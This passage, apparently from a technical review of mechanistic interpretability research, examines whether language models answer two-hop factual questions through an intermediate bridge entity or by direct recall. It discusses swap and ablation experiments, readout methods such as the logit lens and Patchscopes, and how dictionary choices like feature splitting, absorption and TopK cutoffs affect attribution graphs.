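| 21 → 63 | $63 \times 2 + 7$ | 133 |
| 42 → 63 | $63 + 7$ | 70 |

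In Sonnet 4.5, each swap raised the matching answer from a negligible probability to the top prediction. An association between 63 and one particular answer can't explain both results. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" also produced 70, as expected if the model had turned "$\times\,2$" into an instruction to double.

The researchers also checked the order of the steps in Opus 4.5. They replaced each value at one layer at a time, using average activity from other sums instead of the lens. Changing 21 altered the answer only around 71% of the way through the model, changing 42 only around 79%, and changing 49 only in the last few layers.

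This is strong evidence for separate steps, but it comes from one kind of problem. In the same model, Sonnet 4.5, swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to have happened outside the J-space.

Huang and Wang instead excluded the names of capitals when they selected directions for a country. This prevents the swap from using the "Canberra" vector, but the "Australia" vector may still overlap with it. They also edited every decoder layer, and the activity they copied from later layers of the Australian run could already have contained the answer. A stricter test would remove the direction for "Canberra" from the inserted activity and edit only layers where inserting "Canberra" directly has no effect. If the capital still changed, later layers would have had to compute it from the country.

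## Whether models pass through the bridge entity or take a shortcut

A successful swap shows that later layers can use an inserted bridge entity, such as "ant" in place of "spider", but not how much the model's original answer depended on the bridge. The model may also have learned that answer as a direct association. Researchers have tried to distinguish the bridge route from the direct one since early 2024, mostly with methods that don't use learned features.

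### Stepwise retrieval, direct recall and mixtures

Suppose a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". If it retrieves facts in steps, it must first find John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then use that result to look up his spouse.

If the model relies on direct recall, it gets "Yoko Ono" directly from the song's title and the word "spouse", perhaps because the song and her name often appear together in training text. The model may still represent John Lennon, but its answer doesn't depend on that representation. Direct recall could also happen with the Bryant prompt and the Dallas prompt, whose graph has a direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin".

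A model could also combine the two routes on every question, or answer some questions in steps and others directly. Averages over questions can't distinguish these cases. If removing the bridge features lowers accuracy from 100% to 60%, every answer may depend partly on the bridge, or 40% of the answers may depend on it completely.

### Measuring each hop separately

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 models for each of the two hops. For the first hop, they used the logit lens to measure how strongly the model represented the bridge entity at the end of its description. The score for Stevie Wonder should be higher in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" than in the same prompt about "Thriller". For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the full prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They then used a gradient to check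 whether representing Stevie Wonder slightly more strongly would make the two sets of predictions more similar.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the first test succeeded in 71% of cases at the best layer and the second in 64%, where chance would give 50%. Both succeeded together in 46% of cases, which is about the rate expected if the two results were independent ($0.71 \times 0.64 \approx 0.45$). The 70-billion-parameter model did better on the first test (78%) but worse on the second (61%). Results also varied widely by type of question. For 12 of the 52 types, the 70-billion-parameter model passed both tests in more than 64% of cases.

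The gradient gives only the direction of the change, so the second test can detect a stepwise route that contributes very little to the answer. Yang and colleagues said they were looking for signs that the route exists, even where another route largely determines the output.

### Bridge entities that arrive too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied when each entity appears. For each of six open models, they first removed the questions that the model could answer from part of the prompt. For example, they dropped a question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" when the prompt was shortened to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

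Patchscopes reads a model's activity by copying a vector from one prompt into a second prompt designed to make the model describe what the vector represents. When LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity was readable at the end of the first hop in 49% of cases, first appearing at layer 7.7 of 40 on average. The answer was readable at the final token in 71% of cases, first appearing at layer 16.9 on average. The bridge entity thus appeared in earlier layers than the answer on average, as expected if the model retrieves the facts step by step.

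Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail when the bridge entity appears too late, after the layers that store the second fact. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 for correct answers and 11.9 for incorrect ones. Only four of the six models showed any such delay.

A second experiment also supported the idea. The researchers copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same token, so the model processed it again. This "back-patching" corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and token. But they counted an answer as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the corrections may be due to chance.

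### When the bridge entity competes with the answer

A model can also find the bridge entity and then give it as the answer. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) tested Llama2-7B on 568 questions about people, worded like "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model answered 52.3% of them correctly. In 42.4% of cases it named the bridge entity, as if answering with Mozart's mother, Maria, instead of her husband, Leopold. In the other 5.3% it skipped the first relation, as if answering with Mozart's own wife.

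Logit flow, a method developed to compare right and wrong answers, finds the neurons that most increase the final answer's log-probability, then traces back to the earlier neurons that activate them, recording the layer and token of each. When the model wrongly gave the bridge entity as its answer, the token for the first relation ("mother") had a stronger influence than when it answered correctly. Activation patching showed a similar pattern.

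Yu and colleagues attribute this to the order of the layers. In the wrong answers, information about Maria reached the final token around layer 28, which left only a few layers to look up her husband. Those layers raised the score for Leopold, but the same information raised the score for Maria more. This partly agrees with Biran and colleagues, but Yu and colleagues found that the second lookup does begin.

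Ablation results can also be hard to interpret if researchers measure Leopold's logit minus Maria's. Removing a Maria feature late in the model could increase this difference, even though the model needs to identify Maria to answer in steps. Removing the feature in an earlier layer could decrease it.

As a remedy, Yu and colleagues added a component that feeds the activity of later layers from a first pass into an early layer. After they trained it, Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 8.8% to 42.7%. The baseline was the original model, without the additional training, so that training may account for part of the gain.

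### Correct answers without a readable bridge

Models sometimes answer correctly with no sign of the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave Llama 3 (3B) two-step tasks and examined the cases where it got each step and the whole task right. When the model had to find the opposite of an English word and translate it into Spanish, the logit lens showed the English opposite before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the logit lens never showed the director.

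They scored each example by the bridge entity's best reciprocal rank in any layer, which is 1 if the bridge is the top-ranked token and 0.5 if it is second. In 82% of examples, the score was at least 0.5 or below 0.1. The model therefore seems to represent the bridge clearly on some questions and hardly at all on others. This suggests that it goes through the bridge on some questions and takes a shortcut on others, rather than blending the two evenly on every question.

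For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding closely approximates the answer's output vector. The better this approximation was, the weaker the signs of a bridge entity ($r^2 = 0.65$ across 12 tasks). The model may not need an intermediate step for such tasks, because the same shift gets it close to the answer every time.

The model could still represent the director in a form that the logit lens misses, as the Jacobian lens has shown for other concepts. This is less likely because Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a form of Patchscopes, and their interventions on the model's activity agreed with the readouts.

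### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model always retrieves facts in order, the answer shouldn't become readable before the first bridge entity. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (January 2026) reported that it often does. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B on questions with two to four hops, using only those where the model knew each fact and answered the whole question correctly. The table gives their results for Llama3-8B. The last column covers only questions where both entities were readable.

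| Hops | First bridge, at the subject (average layer) | Answer, at the final token (average layer) | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On average, the answer came before the first bridge only on four-hop questions, but it also came first in more than a third of individual two-hop questions.

Readouts from such early layers are noisy. When a vector contains little information, Patchscopes tends to produce common countries and cities, which can match the right entity by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of readouts least related to the question. On four-hop questions, the answer's lead over the first bridge shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with one version of this filter and 0.8 with another. In GPT-J, on average, the answer didn't appear before the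 first bridge for any number of hops. The result is a good reason to doubt that models always work in strict order, but it is weaker evidence that they usually work out of order.

To explain the inversions, Liu and colleagues write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes. In simplified notation, for a question with $n$ hops:

$$P(\text{answer}) \approx w_{\text{step}}\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n) + w_{\text{direct}}\,q + \text{other routes}$$

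The first term is the stepwise route. Its weight, $w_{\text{step}}$, is how likely the model is to take that route on this prompt, and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of getting each step right. The second term is direct recall, which skips the bridge entity and gives the answer with probability $q$. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, the product is 0.81 for two hops but only 0.66 for four, so direct recall can matter more as chains get longer.

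Liu and colleagues don't estimate the formula's weights, so it is a way of thinking about the computation rather than a fitted model. The formula also adds probabilities, whereas routes in a transformer add their contributions to the residual stream and the logits.

They also tested whether early activity at the end of the prompt affects the answer. They ran the model once normally and once with random noise added to the subject's embedding. They then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how far the answer's probability fell:

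$$\mathrm{IE}(i,l) = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patch}}^{(i,l)}$$

Here $i$ is the token and $l$ is the layer. Researchers more often do the reverse and restore normal activity in a noisy run, but noise in the subject could disrupt every route before the restoration.

In GPT-J, adding noise to early-layer activity at the last few tokens had a larger effect than adding it at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama3-8B, noise at the last tokens had a much smaller effect than noise at the subject. Liu and colleagues conclude that early recall of the answer acts like an intuition, and that weaker models rely on it more. But the noise alters all the information about the subject that has reached the last tokens, so its effect doesn't show that an early representation of the answer was responsible.

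They also reinterpret back-patching. Copying late activity into an early layer might give the model another chance to complete the second hop, as Biran and colleagues thought, or it might strengthen direct recall of the answer. The success rates alone fit both explanations.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Models often fail a two-hop question even when they know both facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that this failure rate fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion, with no improvement between the two largest models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied the problem in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026). They trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly which facts and combinations the models had seen.

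The experiment used 2,000 invented entities and 200 invented relations. Each entity had 20 facts, for 40,000 in total, and an eight-layer model learned all of them. The model also trained on 273,600 two-hop questions that combined facts from a randomly chosen 95% of the set, which we call "practised" facts. It saw the other 5% only as single facts.

The table shows accuracy on new two-hop questions. The last two columns are for "looped" models, in which the upper half of the layers reuses the weights of the lower half. The real facts came from Wikidata, a public database.

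| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped, invented facts | Looped, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Unpractised | almost 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | almost 0% | 84% | 66% |

The standard model could combine facts in steps, but only if it had used the second fact that way before. It could not have simply memorised the answers in the first row, because those combinations were not in the training set.

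The same model had initially memorised the answers. At an early checkpoint, the answer to a training question was already probable in the middle of the network, although the bridge entity wasn't yet clearly represented. Later in training, the bridge became readable at layer 5 on the first relation's token, and the answer emerged only in the layers after that.

To test whether the model used this bridge representation, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with one from a different fact about the same entity. If the model represents an entity the same way whichever fact leads to it, the answer should stay the same. Early in training, the answer usually changed. Replacements from practised facts preserved the answer more often from about the time the model learned to answer new combinations of those facts. Replacements from unpractised facts began to preserve it later, when the model also began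 to answer questions whose first fact was unpractised. Random noise in the same position damaged the answers, so the model wasn't ignoring it.

The failures came from the upper layers. On single-fact questions, the model's lower layers find the answer and its upper layers mostly convert it into an output. On two-hop questions, the bridge isn't ready until layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they had learned to do only for practised facts. Consistent with this, blocking the final token's attention to the preceding token in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected single-fact questions but reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. Training the upper layers on unpractised facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words, substantially improved the failing cases. A looped model doesn't need this training because its upper layers have the same weights that learned the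 facts in the lower layers.

A bridge feature can therefore be correct and readable but still useless for a particular question if later layers never learned to use it with the relation in that question.

Zhang and colleagues' training data was much denser in two-hop questions than ordinary text, with 7.2 for every practised fact. They cite earlier work that found generalisation only above a ratio of about 5.4, while a standard collection of real multi-hop questions has a ratio of about 0.5. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with ordinary pretraining on a very simple two-hop question about birth years and found most of them close to random guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of text, and mostly vanished when 500 tokens of background text were added to the prompt. Those runs are small by current standards,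 and the swaps on Claude models suggest that larger models use stepwise routes much more often.

### A real ablation effect with mostly direct recall

An invented example shows why an ablation can't settle the question. Suppose a model answers the Bryant prompt by direct recall with a weight of 0.75 and through California with a weight of 0.25. Bryant always leads to California, and each route then gives Sacramento with a probability of 0.8. The total is

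$$0.25\times 1\times 0.8 + 0.75\times 0.8 = 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$$

Removing the California feature eliminates the first term, and the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The feature is an intermediate step on one route, but the other route contributes three quarters of the original probability.

The next table compares this model with one that uses only the stepwise route. In the last row, the prompt names a New York player, so direct recall would give Albany.

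| Intervention | Mostly direct recall | Entirely stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sacramento 0.8 | Sacramento 0.8 |
| Remove California | Sacramento 0.6 | Sacramento 0 |
| Swap California for New York | Sacramento 0.6, Albany 0.2 | Albany 0.8 |
| Change the player, hold California fixed | Albany 0.6, Sacramento 0.2 | Sacramento 0.8 |

Ablation lowers the probability of Sacramento in both models, so reporting only that drop would not distinguish them. The last two interventions produce different answers.

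The example assumes that the two routes keep the same weights after an intervention. If direct recall takes over when the stepwise route fails, ablation will make the stepwise route look less important than it was in the normal run. A swap is less vulnerable to this, since the stepwise route still produces an answer, but a swap at several times the normal strength could let even a minor route determine the output.

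### What a feature test has to show

To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to test the same question in two ways, by swapping the bridge entity and by changing the subject while holding the bridge fixed. The inserted bridge should be about as strong as it is on a normal run. Researchers should also report results for each question, because an average could hide two groups of questions that the model answers by different routes.

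If the answer still changes when researchers hold the California feature fixed, they would have to look for a second representation of California, for example at another token or in a later layer, before attributing the remaining effect to a shortcut.

The choice of questions matters as much as the intervention. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions a model could guess. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is the year, 1984, but a model could answer "United States" without it if her name and that country appeared together in its training text.

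Removing part of the prompt, as Biran and colleagues did, is an easier filter that doesn't require access to the training data. It can miss an association that depends on the full wording. It can also discard good questions, because a model given "The spouse of Imagine is" might still infer John Lennon from the song. A correct two-hop answer also suggests a shortcut if the model gets one of the separate facts wrong, since it probably didn't use that fact to reach the answer.

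Filtered questions test whether a model can work through a bridge entity when it has no memorised pair to rely on. A model that can do this may still rely on a memorised pair when a familiar one is available, as with Bryant and Sacramento or Dallas and Austin.

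## How much depends on the dictionary and the chosen example

Whether researchers find a California feature with a large effect depends on the dictionary they trained, the thresholds they set and the prompt they chose, as well as on whether the model uses California to answer the Bryant question. Another dictionary could divide the same activity into different features, with different ablation scores, even though the model's computation was the same.

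### Concepts without a feature

Even very large dictionaries lack features for many things that a model has learned about. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder, which had 34 million features.

If the dictionary has no feature for Camden, the autoencoder may represent part of the activity about Camden with a broader feature, such as one for London, and leave the rest in the error term. Suppose this activity adds 2 to the logit difference and the London feature captures a quarter of it. Ablating that feature lowers the logit difference by 0.5, while the other 1.5 remains in the error term, which the ablation doesn't change. Someone who ranked only the features could conclude that the model relied weakly on London and on nothing more specific. Scoring the error term too would show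 that the features missed something important, but wouldn't identify it.

In an attribution graph, missing features show up as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure their effect with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels only through features. The completeness score is the share of the input to influential nodes that doesn't come from error nodes, so a path that includes an error node can still count in part. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", whose next word is "telephone", graphs built from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Paths in per-layer graphs tend to be longer, so they are more likely to pass through an error node.

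### California as three features

Larger dictionaries often divide one broad feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some, and the features in larger dictionaries were narrower still.

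Suppose a small dictionary has one California feature, with an activation of 1.5 on the Bryant prompt. A larger dictionary has three, for California in sports writing, in politics and in addresses, each with an activation of 0.5. To keep the example simple, all of them point in the same direction, so the three together add the same vector as the single feature. If $s$ is the total activation, later layers might use it in either of two ways, both of which give a logit difference of 3:

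| Features removed | Effect if the logit difference is $2s$ | Effect if it is $3\min(s,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| The single California feature | 3 | 3 |
| One of the three | 1 | 0 |
| Two of the three | 2 | 1.5 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

In the first case, a Lakers feature with an effect of 1.2 would rank below the single California feature but above each of the three narrower ones. In the second, removing any one of the three has no effect, because the other two still supply enough. The slope at $s=1.5$ is also zero, so attribution would miss them too. A researcher who tested the larger dictionary's features one at a time could conclude that California played no part.

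Ablating related features as a group solves this, but researchers then have to choose which features to include. If they kept adding features until the effect was large, almost any label could look important. They can avoid this by choosing the groups before measuring any effects, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the Dallas prompt.

### When a narrow feature absorbs a broad one

In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over cases that a broader one should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

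On the Bryant prompt, a Lakers feature could absorb California. If its decoder direction included part of the California direction, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activity with the California feature at zero. The sparsity penalty favors this because it uses one fewer feature. Ablating the California feature would then have no effect, while ablating the Lakers feature would remove both the team and the state, so the test would attribute the effects of both to the Lakers feature.

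In Claude 3 Sonnet, the California feature was active and removing it affected the output, so absorption wasn't complete. Partial absorption could still explain why the Lakers feature had a large effect at a layer where the model already represented California.

### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether graphs built from these imperfect features predict the effects of ablation. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence, which counts all its paths to the output, predicted the change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation.

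The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. A correlation of 0.72 is good agreement, but the test was somewhat lenient. It compared only the sizes of the effects, not their signs. The intervention also held MLP outputs fixed over three layers, and within those layers the method nearly guarantees that direct effects will match the graph.

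The comparison of the real model with the local replacement model, mentioned earlier, was a stricter test. One layer after a change, the resulting shifts in the two models' activity had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a squared error of about 0.4 relative to the size of the shift. Over later layers, the shifts diverged more in size than in direction, perhaps because the replacement model fixes the numbers used for rescaling. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed the model's activity more accurately. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's immediate effects than for a long chain of effects.

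The pruning threshold also affects which steps a reader sees. On the acronym prompt, the completeness score is 0.70 at the usual threshold and 0.87 for the larger graph. A stricter threshold keeps only 27 nodes and lowers the score to 0.58. An intermediate with modest influence could appear in the largest graph but not in the smallest.

Many prompts don't produce a readable graph at any threshold. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt is one of the successes, so it can't show how often two-step reasoning is visible.

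Patel and colleagues searched less selectively. They built graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, used a language model to choose the ten most promising, and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text never mentioned water. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs by hand, so the search doesn't give a success rate either.

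### Features just below the cutoff

An attribution graph normally includes only features that are active on the original prompt, so it can't predict that an intervention will activate a new one. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how much this matters for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the highest-scoring features at each token.

Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. Their activations are 5, 3 and 0. Removing a feature in the previous layer lowers the second score from 3 to 2.8, so the third feature replaces the second and the activations become 5, 0 and 2.9. A graph that keeps the original selection predicts activations of 5, 2.8 and 0, which matches the change in score exactly but misses almost all of the change in activations.

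Li calls a feature's distance from the cutoff its margin. The proposed "margin graph" adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including inactive features, and then selects the highest-scoring features again. Li tested it on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. With TopK autoencoders, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The table shows the median error in the predicted activations as a share of the true change, so predicting no change would give an error of 1.

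| Model and layers | Autoencoder | Ordinary graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 3 to 4 | TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-160M, 6 to 7 | TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The last two rows use the same model and layers, so the large errors come mainly from the TopK rule. With ReLU, an activation rises gradually from zero, so a feature that switches on makes little difference at first. Templeton and colleagues used ReLU, so this problem probably has little effect on the Bryant experiment. In the Haiku transcoders, each feature has its own threshold, and its activation jumps when it crosses that threshold. These transcoders might have a similar problem, but Li didn't test transcoders or two-hop questions.

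Better predictions of the features didn't lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li put each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M on a subject-verb agreement task. The average error in the predicted change in logit difference was 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 error from assuming no change.

When one feature replaces another, the autoencoder's reconstruction can change much more than the model's activity does. In a full rerun, the error term also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test held the error term fixed. Some features that switch on or off after an ablation therefore reflect how the autoencoder divides up the activity, and the model may have changed very little.

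Li also compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Only 20% of the decoder directions in one matched a single direction in another, and the rest needed a combination. Combining one autoencoder's directions reproduced 85% of the other's graph (measured by squared size) when all its features were available, but only 47% when it was limited to active features. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that loss. A California feature could therefore appear in one autoencoder's graph but fall just below the cutoff in another's.

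### The state-capital question in Gemma

Researchers have repeated the Dallas experiment on open models, where others can check the results. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions of the same form, half about US states and half about other countries. They built graphs of Gemma-2-2B with public per-layer transcoders and had a language model describe and group the features.

The language model produced a group of features for the bridge entity on 97 of the 100 questions. For two of the other three, the graph contained the right features but the language model hadn't grouped them. For the third, the pruned graph contained none of these features. Doubling the bridge group's activations made the correct answer more likely, even on questions Gemma had answered wrongly.

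Sensible labels alone would have been weaker evidence. When Patel and colleagues ran the same procedure on addition problems, a language model matched features to their groups 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described a step in the arithmetic.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, grouped features by how they respond to a few related prompts, using the same model with public cross-layer transcoders. One feature seemed to respond to "is" on the Dallas prompt. On other prompts, it also responded to "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so they labeled it as a feature that promotes "capital".

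They tested the groups by suppressing the features for one city, state and capital and inserting those for another. Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps produced the new capital, compared with 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer. When Texas was the target, their automatic groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin worked for 40 of the 49 other states, hand-labeled groups worked for 38, and random features worked for none.

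The 72.8% overstates how often Gemma looks up a capital from an inserted state. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital features, searched for a suitable strength, and counted a success if any attempt worked. They ran the same search with random features, so that comparison is fair. But some successful combinations included features for the new capital, which insert the answer directly.

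Success also depended on the example. Swaps rarely worked when the target was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska, whose capitals Gemma often fails to name even without an intervention. On other two-hop questions, the success rate was 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. Birardi and Paulo refined their grouping rules on pilot examples and didn't measure how much the results depended on the exact thresholds.

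### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can avoid the dictionary by using the model's own neurons, which leave no error term. This seemed impractical after Marks and colleagues found that matching verbs to subjects took far more neurons than features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 200 neurons were enough for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on the same task. Replacing the activations of all the other MLP neurons with their averages hardly changed the model's preference for the right verb form, while replacing only those 200 almost eliminated that preference.

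Arora and colleagues attribute the improvement to two changes. First, they used the activations before an MLP layer's second matrix, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's output, after that matrix has mixed the neurons together, and needed about a hundred times as many units. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers during the backward pass. This method needs one backward pass instead of ten, and with it the neuron circuits were as small as those made of autoencoder features.

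Using the same approach on the state-capital question, they found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons. They had to interpret the neurons by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) automated this step. It records which prompt tokens activate each neuron and which output tokens the neuron promotes, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. Language models write and score a description of each group.

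On the Dallas prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. The table shows what happened when the researchers set all the neurons in one group to zero.

| Group removed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% |
| "not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4% |

The first two results resemble those in Haiku. Removing the place makes the capital of another state more likely ("Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City"), and removing the request for a capital leaves the state as the answer. The Haiku tests used negative activations, which pushed features outside their normal range, but the changes in Llama didn't require them.

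ADAG put neurons representing Dallas and Texas in the same group. Removing that group can't show whether Dallas leads to Texas, because it may remove both. The researchers chose the number of groups, 64, by hand, and a different number might have separated the two. Austin also remained the most likely answer after the group was removed, so some of the support for it came from outside the group. That support could have come from other neurons representing Texas, from backup mechanisms or from a shortcut.

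### What agreement between different units supports

Studies using cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and raw neurons have all found an intermediate step for the state, in three models, so the step is unlikely to be an artefact of one dictionary. The neuron results are especially useful because neurons are part of the model and nobody trained them to look interpretable.

The results are less independent than the number of methods suggests, because the methods all use close variants of one question and start from graphs that hold attention fixed. The researchers also knew they were looking for a U.S. state. The results agree about groups of features and their effects, so they don't show that any individual California or Texas feature is a natural unit of the computation.

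Patel and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running their grouping procedure on Gemma's raw neurons for the same 100 questions. It placed only 22% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60% of the transcoder features. For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", only the transcoder graph had a Vermont group. The model and the prompt were the same, so the group's absence from the neuron graph isn't evidence that Gemma skipped the step of identifying Vermont.
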